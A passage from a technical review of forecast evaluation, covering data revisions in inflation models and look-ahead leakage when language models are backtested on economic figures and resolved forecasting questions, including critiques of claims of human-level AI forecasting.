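where S is the usual variance with its overlap terms, and q is the number of forecasts divided by the number of observations before the first origin. C depends on the covariance above and on how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The multiplier on C is close to zero when there are few forecasts relative to the estimation data, and 0.61 when the two numbers are equal.

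Clark and McCracken simulated pairs of equally accurate models, for which a 5% test should find a difference 5% of the time. With very noisy revisions, the standard test found a difference 11 to 12% of the time for forecasts one quarter ahead, and the corrected test 4 to 5%. With revisions of a more realistic size, the standard test's rate was 5 to 9% one quarter ahead but reached 21% four quarters ahead. The four-quarter rate was also too high when revisions were pure news, so much of the excess at that horizon comes from short samples and overlapping forecast periods.

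The correction can still change a conclusion. Clark and McCracken compared inflation forecasts based on GDP growth with forecasts based on the output gap, using US data for 1985 to 2003. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the difference was significant under the standard test for one of the target vintages they tried, but not under the corrected test.

The test needs larger changes when one model contains the other, as when a researcher adds unemployment to a model that already uses past inflation. If unemployment does not improve the forecasts, the two models are really the same, and noisy data revisions can push the standard test's rate of false findings close to 50%.

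### Eight inflation models on two sets of data

Agyekum and Obese forecast yearly inflation in the consumer price index (CPI) three, six and twelve months ahead. Their simplest model, the random walk, predicts that inflation will stay at its current rate. The AR(1) model predicts inflation as a linear function of its current rate. The Phillips curve adds the gap between unemployment and its average over the past five years. The other five models, an ordinary linear regression and four machine-learning methods, use nine inputs. These also include growth in GDP and payrolls, the gap between long and short interest rates, and inflation in the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), the Federal Reserve's preferred measure.

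They re-estimated the models every month on an expanding window. For the real-time version, they used each input as it stood on the day the agency first published that month's CPI. Both versions use the revised CPI as the outcome in training and scoring, which matters little because CPI revisions are tiny. The table shows root-mean-square errors in percentage points, with the real-time figure before the revised one.

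| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.81 / 0.81 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 2.14 / 2.14 |
| AR(1) | 0.83 / 0.83 | 1.38 / 1.38 | 2.01 / 2.01 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.40 / 1.41 | 1.94 / 1.94 |
| Linear regression, nine inputs | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.73 / 1.43 | 2.17 / 1.78 |
| Elastic net | 0.91 / 0.85 | 1.49 / 1.39 | 2.00 / 1.77 |
| Support vector regression | 1.12 / 1.05 | 1.42 / 1.35 | 1.68 / 1.67 |
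| Random forest | 0.92 / 0.90 | 1.28 / 1.31 | 1.91 / 1.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 1.30 / 1.45 |

Most of the gaps between real-time and revised data are small, and Agyekum and Obese treat none of the 24 as statistically significant. They set aside one comparison with a DM statistic of about 394,000, which they attribute to an estimated variance close to zero. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that revisions don't matter. Overlapping forecasts contain so little independent information that even the 0.39-point gap for the linear regression at twelve months is not significant.

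Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, is the only method with a clear lead at six and twelve months. At twelve months its error is a third lower than that of the Phillips curve, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The six-month comparison (p = 0.097) is the only one of twelve such comparisons with a p-value below 0.10, and chance alone would produce about one.

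Gradient boosting's lead may also come partly from future information in the training data. Agyekum and Obese say that they train on the observations available at each forecast origin, but not whether they drop examples whose outcomes came after it. If those examples stayed in, a flexible model could learn next year's inflation from training examples only a month or two older than the case it has to forecast. Its advantage would then grow with the horizon, as gradient boosting's does. That pattern could also have a legitimate cause, and only the code could show whether the examples were dropped.

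The number of forecasts is also uncertain. Agyekum and Obese report 208, 206 and 204 forecasts at the three horizons, starting in February 2007. But they require 60 months of training data and elsewhere mention roughly 150 re-estimations, which would fit a first forecast in 2012.

Agyekum and Obese used SHAP, which divides each prediction among its inputs, to analyze the random forest's three-month forecasts. On revised data, PCE inflation was the most important of the nine inputs, with an average contribution of 0.78 point, compared with 0.22 for current CPI inflation. On real-time data, PCE inflation fell to sixth place with 0.04, while CPI inflation rose to 0.83. They conclude that the forest's reliance on PCE inflation is largely a product of hindsight, and suggest that the first PCE figures are too unreliable to be useful because the agency later revises them so much.

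### Growth measured across a change of base year

The revisions behind that explanation are implausibly large. Agyekum and Obese report that revisions from the first release to the latest figure have a standard deviation of 3.18 points for yearly PCE inflation and 4.51 points for yearly GDP growth. The largest revision to GDP growth is 15.1 points. BEA's revisions to annualised quarterly growth average only 1.2 points, and revisions to yearly growth should be smaller because it averages four quarters.

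The likely cause is a change of base year. Real GDP is measured in the prices of a reference year, and a price index is set to 100 in its reference year. BEA usually moves the reference year forward in its comprehensive updates, which rescales the whole series. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* warn that the base period of the price index varies across vintages. Growth rates are unaffected if both levels come from the same vintage, but dividing a level on the new base by one on the old base does not give a meaningful growth rate.

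Suppose real GDP a year ago was 20,000 at old prices and has since grown by 2%, to 20,400. The agency then adopts a reference year in which prices were 8% higher and publishes the new level as 22,032. Dividing that by the old 20,000 gives growth of 10.2%. When someone later compares this "first release" with the correct 2%, the revision appears to be −8.2 points. For price indexes, the error has the opposite sign. An index that rose from 120 to 122.4 becomes 113.3 on the new base, so inflation appears to be −5.6% and the later revision +7.6 points.

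The reported figures fit this pattern. The average revision is −1.8 points for GDP and +1.4 for PCE inflation, and the error would produce the same signs. CPI and payrolls, the other two revised series in the paper's growth table, have much smaller revisions. The sizes also fit. If a share p of the observations is off by s points and the rest are correct, the mean revision is ps and the standard deviation is |s|√(p(1 − p)). Solving for the GDP figures gives p = 13% and s = −13 points, and for PCE inflation p = 17% and s = 8.5 points. A rebasing distorts yearly growth for about a year, so one about every five years would affect up to 20% of observations. This evidence doesn't prove that the error occurred. A direct check would compare the paper's figures with the Philadelphia Fed's published first-release growth rates, which the Fed has already calculated from the levels.

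How the error would affect the findings depends on where it occurred. Agyekum and Obese's formula for their inputs takes all values as of a single date, which would avoid the problem. If their program followed the formula, only the table of revisions is wrong. The true PCE revisions would then be much smaller than the table shows, and the shift in importance would need another explanation. If the program instead divided levels from different vintages, the real-time inputs contained false PCE inflation values for about a year after each rebasing, which would explain why the forest gave PCE inflation little weight.

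The accuracy results suggest that the inputs were faulty. The random walk, the AR(1) model and the Phillips curve use neither GDP nor PCE inflation, and their errors barely change between the two versions. The two linear models that use both series lose the most accuracy at twelve months. Their losses may come from the miscalculation and overstate the effect of ordinary revisions. The claim about PCE inflation should not be relied on until someone repeats the analysis with growth rates computed within each vintage.

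Other work supports the more general idea that revised data can mislead researchers about predictors without changing accuracy much. A German study, *Should forecasters use real-time data to evaluate leading indicator models*, found that using real-time rather than final data had minimal effect on the relative performance of GDP models. But in a search for the best combination of indicators, final data could understate the value of business and consumer surveys.

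### Many questions from few dates

Most of this procedure carries over to language models, except for step 4, because retraining a large model at every origin is usually too expensive. Instead, the tester moves the date and the documents forward and keeps the weights the same, unless a separate model trained only on earlier text is available for each origin.

Tests of language models can also pack many questions into a few dates, which makes the sample look larger than it is. An inflation test has one question for each date on which a forecast is made. A tester could ask a language model about tariffs, the dollar, cabinet appointments and climate rules on the same day in October before an American presidential election. The election result would affect many of the answers, so a model that favoured the winner would do well on all of those questions after making only one good guess.

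Survey statisticians have a formula for this. With n questions in total, m questions per date and a correlation of ρ between the results of two questions from the same date, the effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When comparing two forecasters, ρ refers to the difference between their scores on each question. The table applies the formula to 500 questions.

| Dates | Questions per date | n_eff if ρ = 0.05 | n_eff if ρ = 0.2 |
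|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 10 | 345 | 179 |
| 10 | 50 | 145 | 46 |
| 1 | 500 | 19 | 5 |

Suppose one model's Brier score is 0.02 better than another's, and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the 500 questions were independent, the standard error would be 0.0067 and the lead would be three standard errors, which is strong evidence. With ten dates and ρ = 0.2, the standard error is 0.022 and the lead is less than one standard error. Adding questions on the same ten dates hardly helps, because the effective sample cannot exceed 10/0.2 = 50. With a single date, the tester cannot estimate how much the lead varies between dates.

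The formula treats different dates as independent, so it understates the uncertainty when questions stay open for months and the same event settles questions from several dates. Ahmed proposes a block bootstrap to account for dependence both within and between dates. The researcher draws blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement, keeps all forecasts from a given date together, and recalculates the difference between the models each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the difference is. Ahmed's software uses six-month blocks and 1,000 draws.

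The method needs a history long enough to contain many blocks. The inflation data cover more than a decade, yet a single episode, the surge that began in 2021, dominates the average errors. FutureSearch estimates that a current language model can be backtested on only a few months after its training cutoff, which would be less than one six-month block, however many questions the tester writes.

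## Language models asked to forecast economic figures they have already read

Retraining a large model at every forecast origin is expensive, so some economists instead tell the model that today is a date in the past. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, did this with Google's PaLM. Their prompt told PaLM to assume that it was, for example, 15 February 2020, and to forecast US CPI inflation for the current quarter and the next four using only information available by then. They chose dates from 2019 to 2023 close to the deadlines of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and averaged 509 answers for each date and horizon.

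The table compares the mean squared errors of PaLM and the survey. The last column comes from a second run with PaLM's temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how random the model's answers are.

| Quarters ahead | Survey | PaLM | PaLM, zero temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 4.94 | 2.39 | 4.62 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 4.96 | 9.98 |
| 4 | 13.79 | 7.87 | 15.46 |
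| All | 5.70 | 3.02 | 5.80 |

At the default setting, PaLM beat the survey at every horizon except the current quarter, and its overall error was about half as large. At zero temperature, this overall advantage disappeared. The published averages for each year imply that forecasts made on four dates in 2021 account for about three quarters of the gap in total squared error at the default setting. Inflation was then rising far above 2%, and PaLM predicted a slower fall than the professionals did. A model that had read about the surge would have beaten the survey, but so would an economist who expected the surge to last.

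PaLM's training text probably included information about the figures the model was asked to forecast. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici collected the forecasts in June 2023, and the training text seems to have run to within days of that. They acknowledge that the forecasts were therefore not truly out-of-sample.

Naming a past date in the prompt cannot restrict a model to the information available on that date, because the prompt does not change the model's weights. An instruction to disregard 2021 may affect how the model uses what it learned about 2021, but that information remains in the weights.

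### Figures recalled from before the training cutoff

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how much economic data GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a training cutoff of October 2023, had memorized. They gave it the name of a series and a date and asked for the value. For GDP and inflation, they asked for the earliest estimate and checked the answers against the Philadelphia Fed's archive. The table shows the average absolute error.

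| Series | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.15 point | 0.95 point |
| Inflation | 0.04 point | 0.38 point |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 point | 0.26 point |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 point | 0.48 point |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |

Recall was best for recent and widely reported figures. GPT-4o gave the monthly change in payrolls without error for all 108 months before the cutoff, but its average error over the whole period since 1990 was 66%. When given a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, it also named the right month and year 90% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time.

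The model's errors were much larger for figures from after the cutoff, though these samples cover only six quarters for GDP and 17 months for the other economic series. The model still named the exact day for 8% of the sets of headlines from after the cutoff, far more than expected by chance. Some headlines may reveal their dates, or the training data may include some text from after the official cutoff.

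The choice of measure can hide this kind of recall. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the previous two days' closing values, the average error for the S&P 500 was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it, because yesterday's value is a good guess for today's in both periods. But GPT-4o got the direction of the daily change right 81% of the time before the cutoff and only 54% after it.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no prompt can reveal how well the model would have forecast if it had not already read the figures. Let θ be the weights learned from the full training text, and θ_t the weights that the same training would have produced from text available at the forecast origin t. For a question Q, the researcher wants the answer f(Q; θ_t), but can only observe f(Q, P; θ), where P is an instruction such as "use only data before 2010". If the model correctly predicts strong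 growth, it may have followed the instruction and forecast well, or the instruction may have failed and the model recalled the figure. A wrong prediction is also ambiguous, because the model could be imitating what forecasters wrote at the time. They prove that, without further assumptions, any observed answer is compatible with every possible value of f(Q; θ_t).

This result concerns what researchers can infer and does not establish how large the bias is in a particular test. Researchers can try to detect memory's influence on a forecast statistically if they make assumptions about how memory enters it, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) do in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*.

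Lopez-Lira and colleagues also reject the common practice of citing similar accuracy in a small sample from after the cutoff as reassurance. If a model is right 60% of the time, 17 monthly forecasts give a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so a drop to 45% could easily go unnoticed.

Knowing about later events does not affect some tasks, such as identifying the company named in an old article. But a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crisis may judge a 2007 article about housing to be less optimistic than a reader would have at the time.

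### A memory of mixed vintages

Economic figures raise a further difficulty because the training text contains several values for the same quarter. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) examined how this affected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 without web search. They asked the model ten times for the first release of each quarter's GDP growth and averaged the answers, and did the same for the fully revised value.

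Crane and colleagues fitted the model's answers for 1980 to 2019 as a weighted average of the first release and the revised value.

- Asked for the revised value: 0.41x + 0.59y
- Asked for the first release: 0.66x + 0.34y

The second line means that, on average, the model's figure for the first release included about a third of the later revision, y − x. For the third quarter of 2026, with a first release of 3.4% and a later estimate of 4.3%, the same weights would give 3.7%, a figure that BEA never published. The model's figure belongs to no vintage, unlike the value returned by an as-of lookup, which was current on a known date. Where revisions are news, the model's figure also contains information that no forecaster had at the time.

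The mixture arises because news reports mostly cover first releases, while books and research papers written years later use revised data, and many of these texts do not state which version they mean. The weights are averages over 40 years, and individual answers varied widely. Some of the ten answers for a quarter may also have been close to the first release and others close to the revised value, which would produce the same average.

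Crane and colleagues then tested whether figures for later quarters also affected the answers. They asked the model for first-release figures, told it to ignore all later periods, and compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, the difference between actual growth and the professional survey's forecast. A simple comparison showed no connection. After they controlled for current, past and expected growth, a surprise of one percentage point in the next quarter was associated with an answer for the current quarter that was 0.27 point higher in 1960–1989 and 0.16 point higher from 1990 on, excluding 2020. There was no significant effect over the whole period. They call the evidence preliminary, partly because the test assumes the professional survey makes good use of available information.

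The model also made mistakes about which data had been published by a given day. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, Crane and colleagues told it to assume it was 5 p.m. that day and asked for the latest month covered by each of 13 economic indicators, then checked the answers against ALFRED. For most indicators, the model cited unreleased data on fewer than 7% of days. But the errors fell on different days, so it cited unreleased data for at least one indicator on 20.2% of days. In early January 2015, for instance, it treated the December jobs report as already published about a week before its unusually late release on 9 January.

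The opposite error, citing old data when newer figures were out, was more common. Crane and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to name the newer month if it was at least 51% sure. This improved the answers on construction spending but worsened those on consumer prices.

These errors may explain why the model's forecasts did not look impossibly good. In one-quarter-ahead forecasts for 1995 to 2019, it was about as accurate as the survey and often somewhat better. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model remembered enough for later information to leak into its forecasts, but too vaguely to supply exact answers. A plausible backtest score is therefore not evidence that the test is free of later information.

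### Instructions to ignore later knowledge

The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may recall more or less. Researchers have also tested whether stricter instructions help.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters before its actual training cutoff. After that cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, apparently two quarters out of five.

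Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, looked for memorised text instead. They gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress and asked it to write the rest. It completed 344 exactly, and 330 when they told it to consider nothing after the bill's introduction. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, exact copies rose from 60 to 73 when they added a date restriction. Both changes are small enough to be chance, so the instruction made no clear difference.

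Ludwig and colleagues also report that GPT-4o predicted with 91.2% accuracy whether bills would pass the House of Representatives, but this is weak evidence of either skill or memory. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always answering No would have been 92.6% accurate.

### The same figures under a false date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, designed a check that does not require knowing what the model memorised. In *Fake Date Tests*, they gave a model three figures (the Federal Reserve's interest rate, GDP growth and inflation) and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the true date, such as 15 May 2005. The other gave the same figures with the false date of 15 February 2030. Both told the model to use no knowledge from after May 2002, three years before the true date, apart from the figures supplied. A model that obeyed would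 have had the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should have had the same distribution.

They repeated this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, using first releases of GDP and inflation and collecting 100 answers to each prompt. They tested three open-weight models from 2025, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, none of which writes out long reasoning before it answers. For each date they measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and checked how often randomly reshuffling the answers produced a gap as large. All three models failed the test for all three forecast variables, even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates.

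The gaps were widest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, inflation was 3.7%, growth 0.8% and the interest rate 1%. With the true date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts. With the date set to 2030, they put more weight on the risk of inflation.

This shows that the models broke the three-year rule, but not that they used information from after November 2008, since newspaper readers that month already knew about the financial crisis. The models also failed a second version of the test, which moved the knowledge limit to the forecast date. The difference there could come from future information or from legitimate knowledge of the period. Eliseev and Seleznev call the effect of the latter *context bias*, meaning that the model has rich background for dates inside its training data but will lack it in future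 use. At least one answer clearly used future information: Qwen3's inflation forecast as of August 2008 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

A model's forecasts might also change with the date for reasons unrelated to later knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by trying false dates up to 2035 while setting the knowledge limit close to the models' release. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between true and false dates, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the time of year. A model could also pass the test despite using later knowledge, if that knowledge affected both forecasts equally.

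Such failures may occur partly because a model cannot reliably sort what it has learned by date. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) first confirmed that GPT-4.1 could give the correct year for each of a set of twentieth-century events. They then asked it to put lists of those events in chronological order, with 20 trials for each list length.

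| Events in the list | Lists in perfect order |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 0% |

The lists of 20 were still roughly right, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. In a harder task, models had to pick out the US presidents who met a condition, such as being born in Ohio, and then put them in order. Most failures came from picking out the presidents, which is closer to what a date instruction requires than ordering them is.

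Explicit reasoning removed these errors. GPT-5, released in 2025, ordered every list correctly at medium or high reasoning effort and made no mistakes in the conditional task, although it still struggled with longer lists at lower effort. Poor chronology is therefore a weakness of particular models and settings. But to obey a date instruction, a model would also have to keep unlisted later events from influencing its judgement, which sorting tests don't measure.

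### Hiding names and dates

Another remedy is to remove the clues that connect a text to what happened next. In 2023 Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin used GPT-3.5 to predict share prices from news headlines and replaced the company names. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report that the anonymous headlines gave better forecasts than the originals, even within the training period. Glasserman and Lin argued that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its use of the news, and that this harmed its forecasts more than look-ahead bias helped them.

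Longer texts are harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statements of company earnings calls and replaced names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from one of these texts. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft in every call, and gave the correct quarter for 93% of Apple's. The rates would probably be lower for companies that are less widely discussed, but a model that cannot name the company may still identify the industry or the state of the economy.

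Masking can also remove information that a forecaster needs. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which this loss did more damage than the look-ahead bias that masking was meant to prevent. Roy, Misra and colleagues instead filtered out forecasts that looked memorised. They first reported that this improved trading results, then withdrew the claim after finding errors in their backtest.

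It may not be possible to mask much in an economic series. A forecaster needs the recent figures, and an extreme sequence, such as the collapse and rebound of output in 2020, reveals the date.

### A condition for valid prediction

Ludwig and colleagues offer a general rule, which they call *no training leakage*. Let r be a text, such as a headline, and let D_r be 1 if the researcher includes it in the test and 0 otherwise. Let t_r record whether the text was in the model's training data, and let ℓ_r be the error of the model's prediction from it. The test gives a valid estimate of the model's accuracy on the wider population of texts if

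E[ Σ D_r × (P(t_r | D_r = 1) / P(t_r) − 1) × ℓ_r ] = 0

where E is the average over possible samples. The ratio compares how likely the text's training status is once we know that the researcher chose it with how likely it was before. If the choice reveals nothing about the training data, the ratio is 1 and the whole expression is zero. If the researcher tends to pick texts that the model has seen, and the model does well on those, the test overstates its accuracy.

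Several designs meet the condition. The researcher can test a model with fixed, published weights only on documents that appeared after the weights were released, or use confidential documents that never became public. A random sample from a known collection, such as all economics papers from 2000 to 2020, also qualifies because a random draw is unrelated to what the developer collected.

That last design shows why the condition alone is not enough for a forecasting test. A random sample of past GDP reports would satisfy it even if the model had read every report. The result would correctly describe the model's accuracy on the whole collection, including figures it remembered, but would be a poor guide to its accuracy on next year's reports. To measure forecasting skill, the researcher has to define the population as future cases.

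The condition also covers only the texts themselves, and a model can learn the outcomes from other documents. A bank's confidential memo from 2007 may never have entered the training data, but accounts of the bank's later collapse probably did. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the same objection. Testing on events after the model's release avoids both difficulties.

### The case for using these forecasts

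Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici argue that PaLM adapted to the date it was given. Its inflation forecasts as of February 2020 rose from 1.7% to 2.1% and showed no sign of the pandemic, while those as of May 2020 started at 0.6%. When the researchers asked directly for past inflation, PaLM came close to the published figures, so its forecasts were not copies of the outcomes. When they told PaLM to pretend that it was 1 January 2020 and asked whether Queen Elizabeth II was alive, it said she was.

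The question about the Queen proves little, because anyone who knows that she died in 2022 also knows that she was alive in 2020. The other evidence is better, but it only rules out wholesale copying, and a model's forecasts can differ from the exact figures it has read and still be biased towards them.

Other researchers reply that the bias may be small in some settings. Roy and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues that compared models trained only on earlier text with a much larger conventional model. Trading on next-day predictions that either kind of model made from financial news gave similar risk-adjusted returns. Gao and colleagues find signs of memory in predictions of share prices and company investment, but argue that its influence depends on the task, model and prompt. They say researchers should test for it instead of discarding all such forecasts. Neither reply justifies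 trusting an untested backtest of inflation or GDP, because these figures are among the most widely reported in the training text.

Live forecasts are a more direct check. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time. ChatGPT was about as accurate as existing benchmarks in backtests that relied on a prompt to set the date, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. Leakage could explain this gap, but so could context bias, because a model used after its training cutoff may lack the recent news that it had for earlier dates. The backtest was therefore a poor guide to actual use, though it is unclear how much of the gap came from remembered answers.

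## Claims of human-level forecasting on resolved questions

The best-known claims that AI can forecast as well as people are about events such as elections, wars and product launches. Three reports from 2024 and 2025 based such claims on backtests, which compared a language model's probabilities with those people had given before the events.

### A system close to the crowd

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searched for news, summarised the most relevant articles and asked two versions of GPT-4 for three forecasts each. It then averaged the six forecasts after trimming extreme values. The system was tested on 914 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites. All the questions opened on or after 1 June 2023, and the newest model in the system had a stated training cutoff of April 2023.

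The system's Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd. The best model without access to news scored 0.208. The system did slightly better than the crowd only when it could decline to answer. Its largest lead was 0.240 against 0.247, when it forecast only if the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%, the question was at an early stage, and the search had found at least five relevant articles. Only 22% of the forecasts met these conditions, and both scores are close to the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%.

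*Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, published by FutureSearch in September 2024, reviewed this paper and three others. It rated this paper the best of the four but objected to its title, because Halawi and colleagues themselves describe a difference of more than 0.02 as large and their system trailed by 0.03. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declared the conflict of interest.

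Halawi and colleagues took more care over leakage than most. They simulated up to five forecasts per question, with the k-th forecast (close − open − 1)^(k/5) days after the question opened. For a question due to stay open for 70 days, that means roughly days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. They used the planned closing date because the actual resolution date would have revealed information about the answer. A question such as "Will X happen by December?" normally resolves early only if X happens, so a shorter schedule would have been a clue that the answer was Yes.

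Two of the system's models were also quizzed on 20 major events from June to September 2023, and neither answered correctly about any of them. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that could answer correctly about 14% of such events would still have about a 5% chance of missing all 20.

### The "superhuman" bot

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine, which fed news articles to GPT-4o through a fixed set of prompts. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested it on 177 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They assumed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and gave the bot only articles dated before each forecast. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%, a difference of about one question. They called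 the bot superhuman because crowds usually forecast better than individuals.

Critics responded within days, many in the discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming* on the web forum LessWrong. Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier paper, ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. It scored 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd. He also found that GPT-4o could name the Speaker of the US House of Representatives elected in late October 2023, the subject of a question in the Metaculus data. Another participant showed that a date-filtered search could return an article updated after the event in question. FutureSearch added that the bot beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that was not applied to the human forecasts.

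In Halawi's re-test, the crowd answered the same 324 questions, so question difficulty alone cannot explain the gap of 0.054. But the re-test does not prove that leakage caused the original result, and one participant wanted an independent check before trusting the re-test.

### The AIA Forecaster

Both of those systems used models that are now long out of date. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, made a stronger claim with a newer model and documented it much more fully. They work at a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater. In their system, ten agents search the news and forecast independently, and a supervising agent looks up the points on which they disagree. A last step moves the probability p away from 50%:

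log[p′ / (1 − p′)] = √3 × log[p / (1 − p)]

This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%, to correct for the tendency of language models to hedge.

The main human comparison is with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. About eight of them answered each question in a July 2024 round of ForecastBench, and the table uses their median forecast. Alur and colleagues built the MarketLiquid set from 322 prediction-market contracts that resolved in April and May 2025, with five forecast dates for each.

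| Question set | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.108 | 0.111 | – |
| ForecastBench, updated in August 2025 | 602 | 0.110 | 0.115 | – |
| ForecastBench, market questions only | 76 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| MarketLiquid | 1,610 | 0.126 | – | 0.111 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that their system is statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the two larger ForecastBench sets, the p-values for the difference are 0.15 and 0.09. A nonsignificant difference does not show that two forecasters are equally good, and the market's lead on MarketLiquid, which looks clear, is also nonsignificant (p = 0.057). The test also assumes that questions are independent, although the original ForecastBench set has a single forecast origin. Even if the correlation between questions were 0.05, the earlier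 formula for effective sample size would reduce the set's roughly 500 questions to about 19 independent ones.

Before the final adjustment, the system scored 0.1125 on the original set, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110. Alur and colleagues therefore applied the same kind of adjustment to the superforecasters' forecasts, at the strength that gave them the best score, and the adjusted system still scored better. This answers the objection FutureSearch had raised against FiveThirtyNine.

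To limit leakage, Alur and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, whose stated cutoff precedes all the questions, and had another language model look for later information in the search results. They checked 502 of that model's classifications by hand. It had flagged 81 results, of which 16 contained later information, and had missed 9 of the 25 leaks in the sample. They estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leaked, which is lower than the 2.1% they found among the results the checking model had passed.

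Removing every flagged response changed the score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, measured without the supervisor and the final adjustment. A harsher check replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags, and the score rose to 0.1166. These checks make it unlikely that the detected leaks explain the result, but they do not cover undetected leaks or anything o3 had learned in training.

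Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test in August 2025. On 64 contracts that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111. The sample is too small to show which is more accurate. No superforecasters took part, so the test does not address the claim that the system matches them.

In the same test, the system without search scored 0.361 on the live contracts, far worse than always answering 50%. In the backtest on ForecastBench's market questions, the model without search or market prices had scored 0.116, not far behind the market. Leakage through o3's training data could explain the difference, but so could the longer gap between its training and the live questions, or a set of contracts that depended on that week's news.

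### Questions that give away their answers

A model with no memory of later events and no access to later news can still benefit from how a researcher picks the questions. The earlier question about growth up to the end of 2028 could only have the answer Yes because it had already resolved in 2026. Paleka and colleagues also give an example where only No is possible. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher could use that question in a 2025 backtest only because she had died, since a Yes could not be confirmed before 2026.

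Suppose a question asks whether an event will happen by a deadline D, and the researcher collects resolved questions at an earlier date s. If the event has happened by s, the question enters the test with the answer Yes. If it has not, the question is still open and the researcher leaves it out. So

P(Yes | the question is in the test) = 1,

however unlikely the event seemed at the forecast origin. Someone who reasonably gave it 10% in real time scores 0.81, while a model that recognises the pattern can score 0.

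Paleka and colleagues audited several question sets for this problem. Of the 914 questions that Halawi and colleagues used, at least 3.8% (about 35) had resolved early in this way. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In PROPHET, a benchmark from 2025, the share was at least 10%. Halawi and colleagues had kept the resolution date out of their forecast schedule, but it still determined which questions entered the test.

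Even a 3.8% share of the questions could affect the result. If a forecaster without the shortcut would have averaged 0.25 on those questions, using it perfectly would improve the overall score by about 0.01. If the events had seemed unlikely and that average was 0.81, the improvement would be 0.03, as large as the gap between the system and the crowd.

MarketLiquid has the same weakness. Alur and colleagues selected contracts by the date they resolved, so a contract with a December deadline could usually enter the set only if the event had happened by May. They also spread the forecast dates between the opening and the actual resolution, the schedule Halawi and colleagues had rejected. However, they showed the system only the advertised closing date. Any advantage the system gained was too small to put it ahead of the market.

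Researchers who write questions from old news articles face a different version of the problem. News reports mostly cover things that happened, often in odd detail. One question in a set by Dai and colleagues asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the fact that the question exists suggests the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the questions in the set are too specific in this way, though they call the estimate subjective.

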